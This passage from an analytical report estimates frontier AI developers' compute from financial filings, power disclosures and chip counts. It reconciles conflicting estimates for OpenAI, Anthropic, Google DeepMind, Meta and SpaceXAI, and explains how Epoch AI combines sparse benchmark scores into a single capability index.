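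This check still relies on Epoch AI's price of $1.95. According to Tom's Hardware, the filing lists the types of chip that Anthropic uses, but not the share of each type or their power in gigawatts. We can therefore use the filing to test estimates of how much Anthropic spent, but not estimates of how many chips the money paid for.

Other filings give less direct evidence. SpaceX's prospectus doesn't state how much its AI division spent on cloud computing in 2024, but it reports that the division spent $1.176 billion on research and development. Epoch AI treats this figure as a likely ceiling because it also includes staff and the company's own chips. The floor is based on a known rental of 20,000 H100s, which would cost about $350 million a year at $2 per GPU-hour. The resulting estimate is a run rate of roughly $300 million to $1 billion, which is imprecise but good enough for a company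 that owns most of its chips.

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, but *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a leaked audited statement for 2025 that shows costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. The payments to Microsoft are near the $16.3 billion that the press had reported for OpenAI's cloud spending, but the two figures don't cover exactly the same spending. OpenAI also rented from Oracle and CoreWeave, and its payments to Microsoft may have covered more than compute.

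### Research and serving users

A developer's compute spending covers research, training and serving customers, and the split has varied widely. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to serving users or the final training runs of released models. It attributed about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute spending, or $8 billion, to research and development.

Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware calculated these percentages by dividing the company's cost of revenue, $2.38 billion, by its total compute expenses. It estimates that free access to Claude accounted for at most $640 million, leaving at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. A finer breakdown isn't possible because Anthropic runs its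 chips as a shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent an even larger share of their compute spending on research, according to figures Epoch AI took from the documents for their January 2026 stock market listings. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on serving users in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on serving users in the first half of that year.

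Revenue is a poor proxy for compute spending because research takes up so much of that spending. Anthropic earned $0.40 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Applying the 2025 ratio to 2026 revenue would have overestimated compute spending that quarter by a factor of five. The ratio then fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, as compute costs grew faster than revenue.

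A year's research spending is not the cost of a model. Press reports said Anthropic spent $4.1 billion "training its models" in 2025, but that figure almost certainly covered all its research compute, including experiments and runs that never led to a product.

### Hyperscaler capex and its hidden AI share

The hyperscalers spent $230 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier and equivalent to an annual rate of $920 billion. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put expected spending for the whole year at nearly $700 billion. Understanding AI reports that capex now exceeds cash from operations at Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle, but not at Microsoft.

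Companies publish capex as a total and seldom give the part that goes to AI. Meta came closest in early 2025, when it said that most of that year's capex would go to its "core business" rather than to generative AI. However, the core business includes AI systems that choose posts and advertisements, as well as spending unrelated to AI. If a is the share of capex that goes to AI of any kind and c is the core business's share, these recommendation systems take the following fraction of AI capex:

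(a + c − 1) / a

Epoch AI considered the case where c is 51%, just enough to be "most". If 60% of capex is for AI, recommendation systems get 18% of the AI money. They get 30% if the AI share is 70%, and 51% if it is 100%. A higher c would raise all three results, so Meta's statement barely narrows down the split.

Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025, but it is unclear whether that half was measured in power, dollars or computing speed. The cloud half includes compute for the Gemini models Google sells to businesses. Google's accounts have a separate line called "Alphabet-level activities", $16.8 billion in 2025, which is mainly shared AI research but also covers legal costs and philanthropy.

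Even capex that is certainly for AI does not measure the compute available in the same quarter. Axios notes that some of it pays for future capacity and for maintaining existing systems. Companies also expense the cost of chips gradually, through depreciation. xAI's first Colossus data centre cost about $6 billion in capex in 2024. Assuming a six-year life and a September start, Epoch AI calculates that only about $300 million would have appeared as an expense that year. Comparing one company's capex with another's expenses can therefore be wrong by a factor of 20.

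### What a gigawatt costs

Analysts use a cost per gigawatt to convert between spending and data centre capacity. Epoch AI's model of a typical one-gigawatt site includes $38 billion of upfront capital spending and $0.9 billion a year in running costs. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning the site, so a 10% rise in server prices raises that total by about 6%.

Under the model, the hyperscalers' entire $230 billion of capex would have paid for about 6 gigawatts of typical AI data centres. The AI capacity they bought must be lower, by an amount that depends on the undisclosed share of capex spent on AI.

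It also helps explain why an owner's costs and a tenant's rent differ. Spreading $38 billion over six years and adding running costs gives about $7.2 billion a year. At the 1,240 H100e per megawatt estimated for Abilene, a gigawatt of IT power has 1.24 million H100e, so each costs its owner about $0.67 an hour. If the gigawatt covers the whole facility, the cost is $0.80 to $0.93, depending on the PUE. Buildings last longer than six years, which would lower these figures, while interest would raise them. Meta's estimated rental price of $1.34 is well above this range, and the $4.50 in Google's deal with SpaceX is several times higher. A tenant's annual spending therefore has to be converted into compute at rental prices, and an owner's capex at construction costs.

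A single cost per gigawatt is also less suitable for companies that design their own chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, which has similar peak speed.

### When suppliers invest in their customers

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both have promised more. Anthropic rents computing capacity from both companies. Critics call such arrangements circular because some of the money returns to the investor.

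Suppose Google invests $10 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic spends it on renting Google's chips, and Google uses the rent to buy more TPUs through Broadcom. The same $10 billion appears as funds raised by Anthropic, Anthropic's compute expense, Google's cloud revenue, Google's capex and Broadcom's revenue. Adding these five figures gives $50 billion of "AI investment", although Google bought only $10 billion of chips. An analyst can avoid this by counting at only one point in the chain, using chipmakers' revenue to estimate how many chips were sold or developers' compute expenses to estimate who uses them.

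Suppliers' investments can cover only part of Anthropic's commitments. Amazon and Google would invest up to $76 billion, including sums that depend on conditions. Anthropic has committed to pay the two companies at least $224.5 billion, according to its original filing, so about two-thirds of that has to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

Sales through cloud companies create a related problem because developers account for them differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude, and 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their marketplaces. Anthropic records the full price as revenue and pays for the computing. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models and did not pay for the chips that ran them. Epoch AI estimates that the choice of method can change a developer's compute estimate by 10–25%.

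Hutcheson (2026) points out in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that frontier developers now plan infrastructure that costs far more than their profits. In some deals, a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom guarantees the debt. Hindustan Times reports one such deal for $35 billion and another for $63 billion. Neither Anthropic nor a hyperscaler owns these chips, so a tracker that follows only the five hyperscalers' capex would miss them.

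## Reconciling conflicting sources on how much compute each developer uses

Analysts can often estimate a developer's computing capacity from several sources, such as its electrical power, its cloud bills or the chips its parent company owns, but the estimates rarely match. Reconciling them means finding a value that fits several imperfect sources and explaining what does not fit. Epoch AI has done this for five frontier developers at the end of 2025 and published its inputs, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

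### The procedure

1. Fix the definition. Epoch AI, for example, counts every chip available to a developer, even those that happen to be idle.
2. List the possible routes to an estimate and trace each one to its origin, to avoid counting one source twice.
3. Convert every route to the same unit and date. OpenAI's power capacity tripled during 2025, so a mid-year figure would be more than 40% too low for December.
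4. Write each uncertain input as a distribution and run a Monte Carlo estimate for each route.
5. Compare the results, taking their uncertainty into account.
6. If the gap is too large to be chance, test each possible explanation. It has to work in the right direction and be large enough.
7. Combine the routes, or choose one and keep the others as checks.

### OpenAI's power and its spending

OpenAI told investors that it had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate OpenAI's chips from this capacity, Epoch AI assumes that the company rents almost only Nvidia chips, on multi-year contracts. The mix of chips OpenAI added each year should then resemble the mix Nvidia sold that year, after a delay for installation.

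An H100 or H200 needs about 1,453 watts of IT power, including its share of the server and network, so a megawatt runs 688 H100e. A GB200 chip of the Blackwell generation needs 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, which gives about 1,210 H100e per megawatt. With roughly three of the older chips for every two Blackwells, the average is 945:

1,900 MW × 945 H100e per MW = 1.80 million H100e

The full model also includes OpenAI's remaining A100s, an older and less efficient chip, and treats the following inputs as uncertain.

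| Input | Distribution | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Up to 50 MW either way | OpenAI rounded to 0.1 GW |
| Meaning of "power" | 90% chance of IT power; 10% chance of facility power, which is 1.1–1.7 times higher | OpenAI did not define the term |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's figure | True value 0.90–1.20 times the stated one | Possible internal errors |
| Delay between sale and use | 0.5–2 quarters | Determines how many chips are Blackwells |
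| Networking and other IT overhead | 1.00–1.35 | Varies between sites |

The median estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Rounding hardly matters for 2025, when 50 megawatts was under 3% of the total, but it matters more for 2023, when 50 megawatts was a quarter of the total.

The spending-based estimate starts from reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew at a steady exponential rate, the run rate at the end of 2025 was about $24.5 billion a year. Epoch AI's model divides an estimated run rate by rental prices at the time, which gives a median of 1.64 million H100e (1.14 to 2.41 million). At a run rate of $24.5 billion, that median implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour.

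The two medians differ by 6%, far less than either route's uncertainty. The estimates for the end of 2024 agree less closely. The power route gives 384,000 H100e (276,000 to 485,000), and the spending route gives 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000), which is 32% higher. If the errors are independent, this gap is still less than one standard deviation of the difference between the routes, so the uncertainty in the estimates is enough to explain it.

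A third, much vaguer piece of evidence is Nvidia's statement in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself with that phrase. Companies often name a customer that accounts for more than 10% of revenue, and 1.74 million H100e is about 13% of the 13 million that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. But Nvidia did not say it used that threshold, so its statement supports only the rough size of the 1.74 million estimate.

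### Pooling the two estimates

A standard way to combine estimates is to average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Errors in this field mostly multiply, so it works better to average the logarithms of the estimates. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate that is twice the true value is as far off as one that is half of it.

The calculation needs a standard deviation σ for each route. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, a 90% interval spans 3.29 standard deviations:

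σ = ln(upper end / lower end) / 3.29

Each route's weight is proportional to 1/σ², the inverse of its variance.

| Route | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | ln(median, millions) | σ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.74M | 1.25–2.19M | 0.554 | 0.170 | 64% |
| Spending | 1.64M | 1.14–2.41M | 0.495 | 0.228 | 36% |

The weighted average of the logarithms is 0.64 × 0.554 + 0.36 × 0.495 = 0.533, and e^0.533 gives a pooled estimate of 1.70 million H100e. If the two errors are independent, the pooled standard deviation is:

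σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) = 0.136

This gives a 90% interval of 1.36 to 2.13 million. The upper end is 1.57 times the lower end, compared with 1.75 times for the power route alone, so pooling seems to have made the estimate noticeably more precise.

That gain depends on independence. If the errors have a correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always move together, the variance of the weighted average is:

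σ² = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights. With ρ = 0.5, σ rises to 0.166 and the interval becomes 1.30 to 2.24 million. The upper end is 1.73 times the lower end, which is hardly better than the power route alone. Using the best weights for this correlation, 77% and 23%, barely changes the result.

Errors correlate when both routes use the same conversion factor. For example, if both calculations assume the same mix of chip generations, and the true mix delivers 10% less computation per watt and per dollar than assumed, both estimates will be too high by the same proportion. Averaging them won't remove the error. For these two routes, a shared factor uncertain by about 26% either way would produce a correlation of 0.5. Adding more routes that used the same factor could not reduce the uncertainty below about 26%.

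The true correlation is unknown. In Epoch AI's model of OpenAI, the installation delay changes the computation per megawatt by a factor of 0.83 to 1.16. If the spending route shared all of that uncertainty, the correlation would be about 0.27. The spending route may share much less, because old and new chips had similar rental prices per H100e in 2025.

Other links between sources are harder to quantify. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts is IT power, partly because the alternative would give a "surprisingly low" total of just over 1 million H100e. If Epoch AI finds that total low because OpenAI's spending implies a higher one, the power estimate already depends on the spending evidence, and pooling the power and spending estimates would count that evidence twice.

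Analysts who can run both models don't have to guess the correlation. In each Monte Carlo iteration, they can draw one value for each shared input and use it in both models. This also avoids assuming a symmetrical bell curve, which fits the power route poorly. The power route's interval extends a factor of 1.39 below the median but only 1.26 above, because OpenAI may have meant facility power.

Epoch AI kept the power estimate instead of pooling it with the spending estimate, because OpenAI had disclosed its capacity for the dates in question, whereas annual spending has to be converted into a run rate. This was a reasonable choice. Pooling would have moved the median by only 2%, and the apparent gain in precision assumed that the two estimates were independent, which nobody had shown. Keeping the spending estimate separate also meant it could be used as a check.

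Pooling estimates is riskier when the sources disagree, because the pooled standard deviation does not depend on how far apart the estimates are. Two sources that contradict each other produce the same narrow interval as two that agree, so analysts need to explain the gap before averaging.

### Anthropic's power and its spending

The power estimate for Anthropic comes from its competitor OpenAI. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a memo in which OpenAI put Anthropic's 2025 capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about 74% of its own 1.9 gigawatts. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's.

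In the memo, OpenAI was telling investors that it was ahead and that its lead was "widening", so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. But that bias can't explain the conflict with the spending data, because a true figure above 1.4 gigawatts would make the conflict worse.

Part of the gap came from the leaked spending figure. Replacing it with the $7.33 billion that Reuters reported from Anthropic's prospectus raises the company's share from 42% to 45%.

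Timing explains somewhat more of the gap, because the power figures describe the end of the year while the spending figures cover all of it. Epoch AI suggested that Anthropic's growth might have come late in 2025, which later filings can help test. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Anthropic's compute expense for the first nine months of 2025 at $4.381 billion. That leaves about $2.95 billion for the fourth quarter, an annual rate of $11.8 billion. The annual rate for the first quarter of 2026 was about $13.4 billion, so the rate at the turn of the year was probably around $12.6 billion. This is about 51% of the $24.5 billion estimated for OpenAI, so correcting for timing closes only a small part of the gap to 74%.

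Differences in chip efficiency explain almost none of the discrepancy. Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably use about half of Anthropic's power, and they deliver about 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for Anthropic's other chips. But the older Nvidia chips that OpenAI uses are also inefficient. Dividing Epoch AI's estimates of compute by its estimates of power gives 865 H100e per megawatt for Anthropic and about 890 for OpenAI, a difference of 3%.

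Anthropic may also have paid less per unit of compute. At Epoch AI's median estimates of compute, the run rates imply that OpenAI paid $1.60 per H100e-hour and Anthropic $1.21. Some discount is likely, because Trainium and TPU chips are cheaper than Nvidia's. But if Anthropic's other chips cost as much as OpenAI's, Trainium2 would have had to cost about $0.75 per H100e-hour, less than half of OpenAI's price, for Anthropic's average to be $1.21. If the discount was smaller, Anthropic had less compute than the median estimate. At OpenAI's price, its spending would have paid for about 900,000 H100e.

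The memo's definition of power could explain the rest. If Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts was facility power and OpenAI's 1.9 was IT power, a PUE of 1.2 would put Anthropic's IT power at about 1.17 gigawatts, or 61% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI allows for this by giving Anthropic's IT power an interval of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, proportionally much wider than its range for OpenAI.

Correcting for accounting differences would widen the disagreement between the sources. Only Anthropic's bill includes the chips that cloud companies use to resell its models, and removing them would further lower Anthropic's spending as a share of OpenAI's.

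### The Project Rainier check

Project Rainier is a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the main campus, in Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e and probably also served Anthropic, though the evidence for that is weaker. These estimates do not depend on the memo or on Anthropic's accounts.

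The two sites set a minimum for Anthropic's total compute. If Anthropic had only 45% as much compute as OpenAI, it would have had about 780,000 H100e, with about 670,000 of them at the two sites. That would leave only 110,000 for all the Nvidia and TPU chips that Anthropic rented from Amazon and Google, which is implausibly few. Anthropic's share of spending therefore understates its share of compute.

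The check also supports the assumed chip mix. At 871 watts per chip, the Indiana campus needs about 610 megawatts, or 44% of 1.4 gigawatts. Including the Mississippi site raises the share to about 63%. Both figures fall within Epoch AI's interval of 35% to 70% for Trainium2's share. The exact share matters little, because raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate of Anthropic's compute by 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e.

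A further test is whether Amazon had enough chips. The company disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would need about 1.2 gigawatts. If Trainium2 supplied half of Anthropic's capacity, Anthropic was using about 58% of those chips, which is plausible for the chip's largest outside customer.

Epoch AI's final estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. The spending evidence favours the lower half of that interval, unless Trainium2 was very cheap. The interval mostly resolves the conflict, but only because it is wide enough to include both explanations.

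### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of companies that own large numbers of chips and use many of them for other purposes. Each parent company's total chip count is derived from chip sales, but neither company publishes its AI division's share.

For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with Google's 4.98 million H100e and estimates that 69% were installed and running, which leaves 3.42 million. Since about half of Google's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, according to its finance chief, DeepMind's compute is:

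3.42 million × (0.5 × DeepMind's share of the cloud half + 0.5 × its share of the internal half)

DeepMind's part of the cloud half mainly runs Gemini models that Google sells to businesses, and its part of the internal half includes research and consumer products. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind uses 35% (20% to 61%) of the cloud half and 57% (40% to 81%) of the internal half. Under these assumptions, DeepMind uses 46% of Google's running chips, or 1.58 million H100e (1.01 to 2.55 million).

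Some evidence supports the two shares. The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranks Google third in sales of AI to businesses, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI accepts that order and estimates that Anthropic used less than 1 million H100e to serve all its customers, so it concludes that serving Gemini to businesses probably took less than 1 million as well. The DeepMind estimate therefore depends partly on the Anthropic one.

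SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research took about 40% of Google's total compute. That is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement. If half of the compute serves the cloud business, only 10% would remain for consumer Gemini, search, advertising, YouTube and everything else inside Google. Either SemiAnalysis's figure is too high or the two figures measure different things.

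One way to separate data from judgement in an estimate like this is to trace each input to its source. The figure for Google's TPUs depends on Broadcom's accounts and an assumed price, and the cloud half depends on the finance chief's statement. No document gives the 35% or the 57%, so those are judgements.

If Google's running chips are held at 3.42 million H100e, moving both guessed shares from the bottom to the top of their ranges raises the estimate from 1.03 to 2.43 million, which covers nearly the whole published interval. The shares account for about 64% of the variance in the logarithm of the estimate, and the installation delay accounts for most of the rest. The number of chips Google owns contributes only about 12%, although it is the input with the most evidence.

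The width of such an interval is a judgement. OpenAI's rounding error has a known limit, but nobody can check whether 20% to 61% has a 90% chance of containing DeepMind's share of the cloud half. Epoch AI acknowledges in *AI Chip Users* (2026) that "some guesswork" goes into the distributions. It calls its assumption of 25% to 75% for DeepMind at the end of 2024, when Google had not published the cloud share, "a fairly unprincipled guess".

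The estimate for Meta has the same weakness. Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 1.72 million were running. Commentators on a podcast estimated in mid-2025 that recommending posts and advertisements used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. According to SemiAnalysis, about half of the compute Meta added that year went to the Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI assumes 52%, with a range of 33% to 81%, and describes the choice as "vibe-sy".

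Meta said it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, about 15% of the chips it owned. This sets a rough minimum for the company in 2024, though a single run may have used fewer chips. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, on only 32,000.

Meta was also beginning to rent chips from cloud companies, but the timing is unclear. Epoch AI gives a 25% chance that none of that capacity was running at the end of 2025, and otherwise assumes Meta was spending at an annual rate of $0.5 billion to $3.5 billion. The median estimate for rented capacity adds 91,000 H100e. An error in the assumed 52% could change the total much more, since each percentage point changes it by about 17,000 H100e.

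### The five developers compared

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74M | 1.25–2.19M | Its own power disclosure | Mix of chips; meaning of "power" |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58M | 1.01–2.55M | Google's chip purchases | DeepMind's share of them |
| Anthropic | 1.19M | 0.84–1.72M | OpenAI's memo, Project Rainier | A competitor's power estimate |
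| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00M | 0.61–1.64M | Meta's chip purchases | The division's share of them |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64M | 0.59–0.79M | SpaceX's statements about its sites | Start date of one phase |

The SpaceXAI estimate is the most precise because the company has disclosed how many chips it installed. Its first Colossus data centre and the first phase of Colossus 2 together had 554,000 H100e, and Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for rented chips and smaller sites. The total of 615,000 matches the estimate Epoch AI gave when it introduced the data. The figure in the table is higher because it allows for a one-in-three chance that some of Colossus 2's second phase was already running.

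The order of the top two, OpenAI and DeepMind, is uncertain. If the errors in their estimates are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute than DeepMind. The same calculation gives about a 92% chance that OpenAI had more than Anthropic. Epoch AI considers OpenAI's lead over Anthropic almost certain, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money than Anthropic in 2025. Such evidence from outside the model justifies more confidence than the two intervals alone.

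The table also goes out of date quickly, and updating one row can make another wrong. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the first Colossus data centre, about 280,000 H100e. An analyst who adds those chips to Anthropic's total has to subtract them from SpaceXAI's.

### Models that cloud partners serve

Cloud companies use some of their chips to resell developers' models. Whether to count these chips in a developer's total depends on what the total is meant to measure. The developer earns money from them but may be unable to redirect them to research or training.

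Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting, so Anthropic's total includes these chips and OpenAI's probably does not. The two rows are therefore not strictly comparable.

The size of the difference is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models might add about 25%, and at most 50%, to OpenAI's total. The later methodology treats about 25% as a high estimate.

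Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 sales through cloud partners from the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid those partners as their share. The partners reportedly received half of the gross margin on these sales. If that margin was 40–80%, they received 20–40% of the revenue, which implies sales of $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses a figure of roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue. Because most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training, the chips serving these sales were only about 10% of its total.

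| What counts | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own accounting | 1.74M | 1.19M | 68% |
| No chips serving partners' customers | 1.74M | about 1.07M | 61% |
| All chips serving partners' customers | up to about 2.18M | 1.19M | 55% or more |

The middle row is best for comparing how much compute each developer could devote to research. The bottom row is better for estimating how much of the world's capacity runs each company's models. After OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, OpenAI stopped receiving a share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts. This weakens the case for counting the chips that run those models in OpenAI's total after the change.

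## Combining patchy benchmark scores into one capability scale

A developer's compute is only a rough guide to how capable its models are. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, measure capability more directly, but Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years. The best models then get nearly everything right, so the benchmark no longer separates them.

Testers move on to harder benchmarks and seldom go back to fill in missing scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The 70% that Meta's Llama 2 scored on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, can't be compared directly with the 27% that GPT-5 scored on the much harder FrontierMath.

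Ho and colleagues devised a way to place all the models on one scale despite missing scores, and Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the original research.

### Capability, difficulty and slope

The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

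score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. Analysts use the same kind of curve to infer training compute from test scores, but they fit it to models whose compute they know. For the ECI, they must estimate C, D and α together from the scores alone.

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope of score against capability depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep.

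Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, the expected scores are:

- WeirdML: σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.37) = 59%
- ARC-AGI: σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.97) = 72%

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
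|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better for ranking models close to 145, but WeirdML remains informative over a much wider range.

### Comparing models that share no test

Suppose that three benchmarks all have a slope of 0.1, and that three models have taken some of them:

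| | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 model | 50% | – | – |
| 2024 model | 88% | 27% | – |
| 2025 model | – | 73% | 12% |

The 2023 and 2025 models have no test in common. To compare them, an analyst can solve the formula for the distance between a model and a benchmark, where s is the score:

C − D = ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

The 2023 model scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. If both are set at 100, the 2024 model's 88% on the easy test puts it 20 points higher, at 120. Its 27% on the medium test puts it 10 points below that test's difficulty, which is therefore 130. The 2025 model's 73% on the medium test puts it 10 points above that difficulty, at 140. This is 40 points above both the 2023 model and the easy test, so the formula predicts that the 2025 model would score 98% on the easy test.

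This comparison depends entirely on the 2024 model. If a better setup had raised its score on the medium test from 27% to 37%, the gap between the other two would shrink from 40 points to about 35. The table would not reveal the problem, because it has five scores and five unknowns (three capabilities and three difficulties, minus one fixed to set the zero), so some set of values fits any scores exactly. If several models had scores on both tests, disagreements between their results would indicate how far to trust the link.

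An error in the slope can distort the capability estimates more. If the medium test's true slope were 0.05, the gap between the 2024 and 2025 models would double to 40 points. Estimating a slope requires several models spread over the benchmark's range.

Thin links also occur in real data. In Epoch AI's table for three mathematics benchmarks, five models have scores on both GSM8K and the harder OTIS Mock AIME. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. Both curves are fairly flat at those scores, so these models provide little information about how far apart the two tests are in difficulty. The full index includes other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty that link the two.

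A model with few benchmark scores should get a wide confidence interval. When British and American government evaluators tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, they estimated its overall cyber capability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, therefore reported a wider interval for Kimi K3 than for other models.

### The Bayesian version of November 2026

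Ho and colleagues originally chose the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. For error bars, they measured how far they could move one model's capability before the total error rose by 5%. That threshold doesn't correspond to any particular probability, so the error bars were hard to interpret.

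On 4 November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI published a Bayesian version. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, they made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. The S-shaped formula stayed the same.

A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and uses the data to narrow it. Epoch AI gives capability and difficulty wide, flat priors, so the scores almost entirely determine the estimates. Slopes and noise levels can differ between benchmarks, and the model uses the data to estimate how much they vary. The model includes no assumptions about how capability relates to training compute, release date or developer, so analysts can use its estimates to study those relationships without having assumed them in advance.

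Actual scores scatter around the curve. The Bayesian version estimates a separate noise level n for each benchmark, so that erratic benchmarks count for less. If μ is a model's expected score, the standard deviation of its actual score is:

2n√(μ(1 − μ))

With n at 0.10, close to the centre of Epoch AI's prior, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points for an expected score of 50% and 2.8 for one of 98%. The high score is still less informative because the curve is so flat near the top. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, 10 percentage points around 50% correspond to about 2 ECI points, while 2.8 percentage points around 98% correspond to about 7.

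The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the effect with a simple model fitted to Epoch AI's data. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4.

The Bayesian calculation produces thousands of complete sets of values, called draws, that are consistent with the scores. A model's published ECI is the average over these draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

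### Two anchors at 130 and 150

Benchmark scores can't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Analysts therefore have to choose two values to fix the scale. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty and slope of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead sets these two models at 130 and 150, numbers chosen for convenience.

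In the Bayesian version, Epoch AI rescales each draw so that the two anchor models have exactly these values. The anchors therefore have no intervals, although nobody knows their capability exactly. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to the anchors.

An error in the estimated gap between the anchors stretches or compresses the whole scale. If that gap were 10% too large, a model that should score 170 would score about 168, and other models near the top would shift in the same direction. The intervals of two leading models can therefore overlap even if one is ahead in nearly every draw. Counting the draws in which each model is ahead is a better way to compare them than checking whether their intervals overlap.

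### Which scores and models count

Before fitting the model, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0% and the best attainable score as 100%. On a four-option test, where guessing gives 25%, a score of 70% becomes 60%. Adjusting for faulty questions can change a score more. In the first version of FrontierMath, 43% of the questions in the three easier tiers had errors, so the best attainable score was 57%, and GPT-5's 27% becomes 47%.

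A model now needs at least four rescaled scores between 10% and 90% to receive an ECI. Previously, any four scores were enough. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those near 0% or 100%. The stricter rule excludes models whose scores give little information about their position on the scale, but it could delay a rating for a very strong new model until someone tests it on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI leaves out models released before 2023 because it has too few scores for them.

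### Problems with the scores

A model's benchmark score depends partly on who ran the test, how they ran it and whether the model had been trained on the questions. The statistical methods for combining scores nevertheless treat a score as meaning the same thing for every model.

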